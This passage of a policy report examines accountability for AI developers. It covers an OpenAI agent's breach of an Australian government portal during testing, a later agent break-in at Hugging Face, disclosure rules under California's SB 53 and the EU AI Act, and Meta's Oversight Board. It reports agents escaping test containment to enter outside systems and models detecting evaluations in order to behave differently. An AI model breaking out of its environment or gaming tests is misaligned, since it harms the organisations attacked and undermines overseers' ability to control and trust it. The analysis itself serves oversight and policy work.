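Two parliamentary inquiries wanted to hear from the companies. A Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, chaired by Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, sent written requests to Altman and to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which draws members from both houses and is chaired by Labor's Jo Briskey, held the hearing that dealt with the breach at length.

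Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who flew in from the United States. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) thought Kwon senior enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but noted that Altman would have drawn far more coverage. Kwon made a short statement to reporters but took none of their questions. Two representatives of Anthropic gave evidence by video link.

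Kwon opened with an apology. He admitted that OpenAI's response had been "not good enough" and that the company should have told the affected agencies much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting something it could probably have kept to itself, but his answer suggests that a government's knowledge of breaches like this one depends largely on what the developer notices and chooses to report.

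He made several promises:

- OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated.
- It will review its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.
- It will monitor new models more closely during training.

By then OpenAI had also set up a local taskforce and an alarm for unauthorised internet activity during tests. There was some evidence of improvement, since the week before the hearing it had told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another breach, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

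Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to work out "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions" and should have consulted more people about it. He told the committee that the company would welcome a legal duty to report. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the same of his company and added that it would tell the Australian authorities of any such breach "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case involving an Australian government website, so this promise is untested in Australia.

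The hearing provided real but limited accountability. An elected committee questioned a named executive in public about a specific decision, which is more than customers abroad got from Anthropic in April or from the Commerce Department in June. But the committee was also examining copyright, data centres and training, and some of its questions were gentle. Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, gave Kwon 60 seconds for an "elevator pitch" on what AI could do for Australian parents and workers. The members also had no independent source on what had happened inside OpenAI between 12 August and 10 September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) had described working with Australia on disclosure as one way to "take accountability", but a company can't do that on its own in Bovens's sense of the term.

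### What the committee could compel

OpenAI sent Kwon to Sydney voluntarily. Inside Australia, a parliamentary committee with the usual powers can order a person to attend, answer questions and produce documents, and either house can punish a refusal as contempt. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 set the maximum penalties at six months in prison or a fine of A$5,000 for a person, and a fine of A$25,000 for a company, which is about what OpenAI's review of its agents was costing every 50 minutes.

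A committee's powers don't reach far outside Australia. It could send Altman a summons in California, but it has no officers there to enforce it and could not count on an American court to do so. It could enforce a summons more easily if he visited Australia. OpenAI has an office in Sydney, so the committee could also summon local staff and demand the documents they hold. But the logs of a training run and the messages in which managers discussed when to notify Australia are presumably on servers in the United States.

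Witnesses who come voluntarily still have some obligations. Kwon was in Sydney, so he could have faced punishment for knowingly misleading the committee. That threat was much weaker for the Anthropic witnesses, who were abroad. But the 1987 Act also protects what people say to parliament. A prosecutor could not have used Kwon's admissions to prove a case against OpenAI in an Australian court, and would have needed other evidence, such as the company's blog post. This protection encourages witnesses to be frank, but it also made the hearing a poor first step towards a prosecution.

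Parliament has much more power over its own government than over OpenAI. The Point (2025) explains that the Senate inherited its power to order documents from the British House of Commons and issued more than a hundred such orders between 1901 and 1906. AusTender, the website that lists government contracts, began with such an order. The difference is visible in the public record of the Medicare breach, which shows what Services Australia did through September almost hour by hour, including the minute its staff opened the email. The published timeline has only one entry for the 83 days before that, when OpenAI had the information.

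### What followed by December

On 24 September, the day Albanese told the public about the breach, the government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law and find out whether OpenAI had broken it. Government sources already thought OpenAI probably hadn't, according to an ABC report cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after OpenAI's agent hacks a government portal").

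The Australian Federal Police never investigated the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked them about this through the inquiry. They replied in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action. The government owned the portal, so it was the obvious body to make such a report. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He had called the direct effects of the breach minor, though he still thought it serious.

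Laws against hacking are difficult to apply here because they are generally written for people who know that they are entering a system without permission, and no one at OpenAI seems to have known this in June. Burke said it should never be possible to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach and accepted them all. The ones that matter most for developers would work together with a planned law on national AI standards:

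| Proposal | What it would do | State of play in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Make developers tell the government about misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time | No deadline chosen |
| AI safety regulator | Penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or report incidents late | Announced, with powers still to be legislated |
| Independent assessment | Let the government's AI Safety Institute examine models | Announced |
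| "Failure to prevent" offence | Make it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to stop its model doing harm | An option for officials to consider |

The government's announcement was firmer than the recommendation it was based on. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make it mandatory. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to announce the details of its standards by the end of 2026 and put them to parliament in 2027. A duty to report looks likely, given that both companies have said they would welcome one, but at the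 start of December a developer could still wait 83 days before reporting an incident.

The review also deserves some suspicion. The Prime Minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose own slow response the review should have examined. The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the full report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". He may be right, but nobody outside the government can check his claim against the report, and the breach gives some reason to doubt it. Ministers were asking the public to trust an internal review without seeing its findings, which is roughly what Anthropic's critics had complained about in February.

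California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents, so Australia has precedents, but it still has to decide when the reporting period starts. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from its discovery of the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the agent got in. A developer that monitored its agents less carefully would discover less and have less to report, so a reporting deadline needs a separate duty to monitor. The planned standards may supply one, since they would require companies to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

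It is harder to decide how much to punish a company that reports late but honestly. OpenAI told Australia about a breach that the victim might never have found, and it received weeks of harsh press coverage. If the next developer also expects to be prosecuted, it may choose not to look hard for breaches. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic under its old pledge to pause. The Australian government seems to recognize this problem, since it expects to protect companies that report on time from some penalties. That protection is sensible for the breach itself, as long as it doesn't excuse companies that stay silent after discovering one.

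### Could a smaller state have done it?

Australia obtained an apology, a public hearing, quicker notice of the next breach and promises, none of which OpenAI was legally required to provide. The company paid no fine, and reportedly nobody there lost a job. It acted because of pressure, and Australia could apply a lot of it for a country of fewer than 30 million people.

Part of that pressure was commercial. Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call* reports that Australia is among OpenAI's ten largest markets for paid subscriptions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that the country also has the land and the potential for renewable power that data centres need, and that OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney. In December 2025, Australia had become the first Asia-Pacific country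 to get one of OpenAI's national partnership programmes (OpenAI, 2025). Local hostility could put all of this at risk. A survey in August, before the breach was known, found that 44% of Australians saw AI mainly as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

Political access also helped, but less reliably, because it let ministers raise complaints without ensuring that they knew what to complain about. Albanese could tell Altman directly of his "extreme concern", which few heads of government can expect to do. But the meeting between Marles and Altman produced nothing about the breach.

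If the agent had entered a health portal in Kenya, OpenAI would probably have emailed a warning there too, because its stated criteria for warnings don't depend on a country's wealth. The outcome would have depended much more on Kenya. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock and specialists who could test the flaw, and it still needed five days to confirm that the warning was genuine. A ministry with two overworked technicians might have mistaken the email for spam. The Kenyan parliament could have held a public hearing and invited OpenAI, but OpenAI would have risked much less by sending a written statement instead of an executive.

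Publicity is the one tool that any state can use. OpenAI leaves the organisations it warns free to publish the warning, and a small country that did so might get the attention of foreign journalists, even if it could not get Kwon's. Some of Australia's gains may also reach other countries. OpenAI promised to notify all affected parties sooner, not just Australian ones, and closer monitoring of its training runs should protect websites everywhere. The planned law will help other countries less. An Australian regulator could fine OpenAI for hiding a breach in Canberra but would have no obvious reason to pursue one in Nairobi, so OpenAI could still decide for itself how soon to tell the Kenyans.

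## Disclosure under Californian and European law

California and the European Union require the biggest AI developers, such as OpenAI, to disclose some of what they know about dangerous models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies heavily on developers publishing information. Under the EU's AI Act, most of the disclosed information about a model's risks goes to the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

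| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Presumably those above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A summary of the training data, and sometimes summaries of safety documents |
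| What only the regulator gets | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of using models internally | Technical documentation, full safety reports and incident reports |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days |
| Who enforces the rules | The state's attorney general, in court | The Commission, through its AI Office |
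| Power to stop a model | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law addresses catastrophic risk. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or escaping control.

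A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it looks for such risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

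SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The developer may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had put a pledge to pause in its framework could therefore remove it, as Anthropic did with its own pledge in February, and its only obligation to the public would be to explain the change.

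Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report on these incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

Anyone can report an incident to the office. The text does not limit this to Californians, so a shopkeeper in Kenya could file a report. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

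Some employees have better protection. SB 53 covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings. An engineer who warned a Kenyan regulator or a journalist would have to rely on other laws for protection.

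### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU definition of systemic risk depends on a significant impact on the EU market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, so harm in Kenya would not count by itself. Developers of models with this kind of risk must test them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents, according to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*. The public receives much less information. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the main document that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish is a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The summary is useful to a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books, but it doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's software.

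Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("The European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act.

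The Code's safety chapter gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when developers learn that their model was involved. Signatories give the AI Office a full safety report on each new model, but publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

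Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act and, if the response is inadequate, evaluate the developer's model under Article 92. The Commission is also building its own secure test facilities, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. California's attorney general would have to prove more than 600 separate violations to collect the same amount.

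Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives the right to complain about a model only to companies that build it into their own products. A Bulgarian software firm could therefore complain, but a patient affected by its software could not. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but those authorities mainly supervise AI products and would have to ask the Commission to act against the underlying model. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission if a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. EU law also protects people who report breaches they discover through their work. It covers more kinds of workers than California's SB 53 does and, in some circumstances, protects those who go to the press.

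### The Hugging Face break-in under both laws

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did obvious damage, but it killed no one and destroyed less than a billion dollars' worth of property. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report this to California. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that getting through a network barrier is not deception. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill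 Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would not have caught the break-in. That is slightly too strong for SB 53, because the deception category does not require casualties, but a law about serious incidents should not leave this one in doubt.

If OpenAI did report it, the Office of Emergency Services would get the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualified. The office could pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 would not require anyone to tell Hugging Face. The public would see the incident only as part of an anonymised total in 2027. A developer in Nairobi who keeps her models on Hugging Face would learn no more than that, and she would have to read Californian state reports to find it.

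The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, both briefed them before the incidents became public. Lawyers disagree about whether the companies were required to do so, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says a Commission official told reporters that the Act starts to apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes practical sense, since Hugging Face's users had no reason to care whether the agents that broke in were already on sale, but a court may still reject it.

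Bulgarians could not read those briefings either, but officials in Brussels could ask questions on their behalf. The developer in Nairobi had no comparable officials to ask for her. She could learn a good deal about the break-in, but mostly because Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR chose to publish information about it.

Neither law would probably have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and took place in Australia. Even if the breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to Californian or EU authorities, and could still have delayed informing Services Australia.

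### When transparency produces accountability

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox asked why releasing information so often changes nothing. He distinguishes clear transparency, which reliably shows how an institution behaves and who is responsible, from opaque transparency, which releases information without showing this. He also separates soft accountability, in which an institution must answer for its conduct, from hard accountability, which adds sanctions or compensation. Clear transparency can lead to soft accountability, but hard accountability requires a body with the power to impose it, because publicity works mainly through shame, which has little effect on some institutions.

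A safety report can make a developer accountable only if its audience can understand it, check it and act on it. The Bulgarian patient would struggle with all three. A journalist or campaign group could explain the report to her, but they would need evidence from outside the company to check it, and would then have to persuade someone with power over the company to act.

A hypothetical example shows why clearer reports are not enough. If readers understand half of all misleading safety reports, can check half of those, and get a regulator to act on half of the ones they check, one misleading report in eight leads to a penalty. If reports were clear enough for readers to understand all of them, the figure would rise only to one in four. With a fine of $1 million, the expected fine for a misleading report would then be $250,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

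SB 53 does the most to help the public understand a developer's safety work. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives the state no power to test a model, so officials depend heavily on employees who report problems. The AI Act lets the Commission check developers' safety work and act on what it finds, but the public can't easily tell how well it does either.

Rost also argues that disclosure works better against some kinds of secrecy than others. Each kind comes from one of the six arrangements Rost compares.

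| Kind of opacity | Source of the problem | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company hides something that outsiders could understand | A tool that predicts reoffending for American courts | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have too much to examine | More than 1,250 AI medical devices in the United States | Partly |
| Regulatory | Technical committees decide what words such as "fairness" mean in practice | The EU AI Act | Partly |
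| Epistemic | Inspectors have nothing physical to count | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | A model notices that it is in a test and behaves differently | The UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | A company sets, runs and interprets its own tests | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Under both laws, a developer could publish an honest report about a model that behaved well only during the tests. This adversarial kind of problem is the most worrying one. Rost cites evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations with about 80% accuracy. The EU's planned test facilities would not necessarily solve this, but inspectors who watched a model in ordinary use might catch some of what a test missed. Incident reports also help, since they describe what a model did when it was not supposed to act.

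Rost presents these patterns as hypotheses, and weak institutions could explain them as well as capable models could. Rost also rates the AI Act's accountability as "strained", but mainly because companies assess themselves and member states were slow to appoint national authorities. The Commission had not yet used its powers over the most capable models.

### How well developers have disclosed so far

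The California legislature passed SB 53 partly because of poor disclosure. It found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Stanford researchers and their colleagues, shows a wider problem. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about data, computing power and the effects of models, as well as safety. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed some of the questions. The 2025 scores ranged from 14 to 95, which suggests that companies can disclose a lot if they want to.

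In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an American watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. SB 53 made such a failure a possible offence, but only the attorney general can sue, so the Midas Project could not take the matter to court.

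The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 29 August it sent some developers formal requests for information about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Mondaq reports that it also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined its informal talks about compliance. It is a bad sign that so many had not published the summary, because that is the part of the European system meant for the public.

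On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law required, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press, and she said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. She said requests for information were usually the first step and an investigation could follow. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no penalty.

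This is slow but not yet a failure, since the Commission had held these powers for only three months. Its questions were also better than any the public could have asked, because it could compare the companies' incident reports with the news. The Commission decides whether Europeans ever see the answers.

### Security, trade secrets and control

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish and keeps incident reports confidential so that attackers don't learn dangerous details. This secrecy is reasonable for the technical details of an unrepaired flaw, but harder to justify once the victim has repaired it and the public could safely learn the developer's name, how long it waited and what it changed. California's first annual report on these incidents will include none of this, because the state has to remove anything that identifies a developer.

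Trade secrets deserve less protection. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker kept the method secret, yet the program's predictions were only slightly better than those of untrained volunteers. A frontier developer has more to lose, since competitors could copy a training method, but it can usually describe a danger without revealing how it built the model. Under SB 53, the developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and nobody automatically checks. Having an official read a sample of the unredacted reports each year would discourage exaggerated claims of trade secrecy and take very little work.

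A more serious objection is that disclosure can replace control, because politicians can say they have regulated AI while companies carry on as before. Dean Ball defends disclosure in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, where he drafts a federal law. It would require developers to assess and reduce risks themselves and tell the public how they do it. He doesn't think this would burden them much, because most already write documents describing how they manage risks.

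A law that mainly requires documents companies already produce places little burden on them, but it probably won't stop many dangerous releases. SB 53 improves on purely voluntary reports by punishing false ones and broken promises, but a company could publish an accurate report that its new model was dangerous and release the model the same day. The California legislature seems to have known this, because it wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The AI Act goes further by giving the Commission a way to stop such a release, at least in Europe.

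### Attempts to override state laws

American developers may soon have to follow several state laws like SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, would prefer one national standard, because states could define AI products differently, which would be expensive for smaller firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. Both spoke at a debate described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

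Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump's administration failed to get pre-emption into two bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president can't override state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

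Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill in June 2026 and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed the June draft as written but thought that a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

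Anthropic had its own draft bill, which it shared privately with congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft turned Anthropic's June policy framework into a bill and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, developers would publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, much as they do in California, but would send incident reports to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would examine the developers and warn Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. Developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

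Critics objected most to how hard it would be to stop a model. Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington and show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, the court would give no special weight to Commerce's judgement and would have to consider the harm that stopping the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, from the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft did not mention the harm that might result from not stopping the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

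The draft would also have replaced the main parts of SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois, and prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz mentions that eight states are suing OpenAI and want a court to halt its tests of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Such an order would also protect people in other countries, so limiting state courts' powers could affect them too.

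When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as AI changed, but Hashim points out that Anthropic's own draft bill gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. In June the company had also said that Congress should not block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to Sunil (2026), *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, who thought the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. By contrast, David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, complained that the draft's lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could catch much of Silicon Valley, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после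 критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) ("Anthropic will rewrite part of its AI bill after criticism from specialists") reports.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered on 18 October. He admitted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. He said that the danger thresholds came from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic also planned to propose rules to stop companies from choosing evaluators for their leniency. He still defended the use of a court, because a government could abuse the substantial power to halt a model.

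Anthropic has some reason to fear such abuse, since Commerce shut off its models in June without a hearing. A quick court review would be better, although the judge should weigh the danger of a model as well as the harm of stopping it. But Cimino also said the bill would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could presumably repeat its June order and avoid the court.

Cimino said the draft required a report whenever a model broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. That would seem to cover the Hugging Face break-in, with no need to argue about deception or casualties, and perhaps the Medicare breach too. But the report would go to Commerce, and Cimino did not say that Commerce would have to pass it on to the Australians.

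Both sides then moved towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan proposed this for the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and Democrats will control the House from January. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a federal minimum, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("The head of Anthropic proposes limits on training models"). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they follow the rules. Congress would still have to decide who judges whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. A state law that gave developers 24 hours to report an incident but covered only fatal incidents, for example, would be hard to compare with the federal one.

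## Meta's Oversight Board and the right of appeal

Disclosure laws in California and the European Union give regulators information, but they do little for someone who thinks a developer has made a bad decision and wants it reviewed. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, has let an outside body, the Oversight Board, review some of its decisions since 2020. The board's 20 members come from around the world and can overrule Meta on whether a post stays online. In July 2026, two of them proposed that AI companies set up a similar board. Such a board would probably be much more help to a customer whose account was closed by a developer than to a hospital patient put at risk by a new model.

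### How an appeal works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, created the Board after a terrible 2018. According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the company faced widespread anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which outsiders got the personal details of millions of users, and over hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. An appeal now goes through five steps:

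1. A user asks Meta to reconsider its decision to remove a post or leave one up. If Meta refuses, the user can go to the Board. The Oversight Board's charter opens this route to Meta and to people registered to use its services.
2. The Board chooses a few cases, mostly ones that raise a wider problem.
3. Five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, hear from the user, Meta, outside experts and the public. They compare Meta's decision with its own rules and with international human rights law.
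4. A majority of the whole Board has to approve the ruling, which the Board publishes with its reasons.
5. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must answer in public within 60 days but may reject.

In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, the legal scholars Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discuss how well the Board has worked. Yoshino, who sits on the Board, recalls that it ordered Meta to take down a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Members feared that Hun Sen would retaliate by banning Facebook, but Meta complied. Yoshino thinks the Board has achieved more through its recommendations than its rulings, because many of the cases it rules on involve obvious moderation mistakes. For example, Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after the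 Board recommended it.

Facebook picked the Board's first few members, who then helped choose others, as Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explains. The Board now takes the lead in choosing new members, and a trust formally appoints them. Meta pays for the Board through the same trust, which is irrevocable, so Meta can't take its money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more.

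Meta had considered doing that before it agreed in May 2026 to fund the Board through 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. That article says the new funding is $13 million, while CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* says the Board did not disclose the amount. The Board can annoy Meta this year without losing its funding, but its members know that Meta will decide in a few years whether to renew it.

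### Appeals, rulings and recommendations

The Oversight Board (2025) reported 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected the case. The other 34 were full or urgent rulings. By July 2026 the Board had made more than 200 decisions in all.

Klonick, who studied the Board from inside Facebook as it was being set up, thinks it is misguided to criticise the Board for taking so few cases, since many appeals concern simple errors that Meta is willing to correct. This is a fair defence of the Board as a source of guidance, but it is less reassuring for people whose appeals the Board does not take up.

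The Board says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does what 74% of its recommendations ask. The figures behind this are less impressive:

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, without published proof | 47 |
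| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out or changed its meaning | 26 |

Outsiders can confirm full or partial adoption of 107 recommendations, about a third of the 317 that the Board had made. Some of the others will take years to carry out, so a third probably understates the Board's influence, but the 74% figure includes much that only Meta can confirm. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

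The Board receives appeals from every region, but very unevenly. In 2024, 33% of appeals came from the United States and Canada, which have about 5% of the world's people, and 25% came from Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa, with around 15% of the world's people, sent 3%. Differences in how many people use Facebook must explain part of the gap. Still, a right of appeal that is formally the same for everyone can mostly serve North Americans and Europeans.

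### Decisions the Board does not get to review

Meta decides what the Board may review. Ordinary appeals concern single posts, but a commentary on the Board's website, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, describes "a constant drumbeat" of complaints from users who can't see why Meta disabled their accounts. Meta eventually asked the Board to review an account ban. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist.

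The Board found that Meta's slow review of the threats left the journalist in danger and that delays were also unfair to the banned user. But it made no formal recommendations because the case was a test, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

A more serious problem is that Meta can change its policies without asking the Board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration. The Board complained in April that Meta had acted "hastily". A coalition of more than 250 campaigners and fact-checkers urged the Board's members to resign, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Meta had already replaced American fact-checking with Community Notes, which are comments written by users, when it asked the Board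 how to extend them to other countries.

In December 2025 the Board admitted to "frustrations" with its work, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. In October 2026 its co-chairs publicly commented on how Meta was handling Brazil's elections and an Instagram account called "No Kings" (Oversight Board, 2026), but such statements do not bind Meta.

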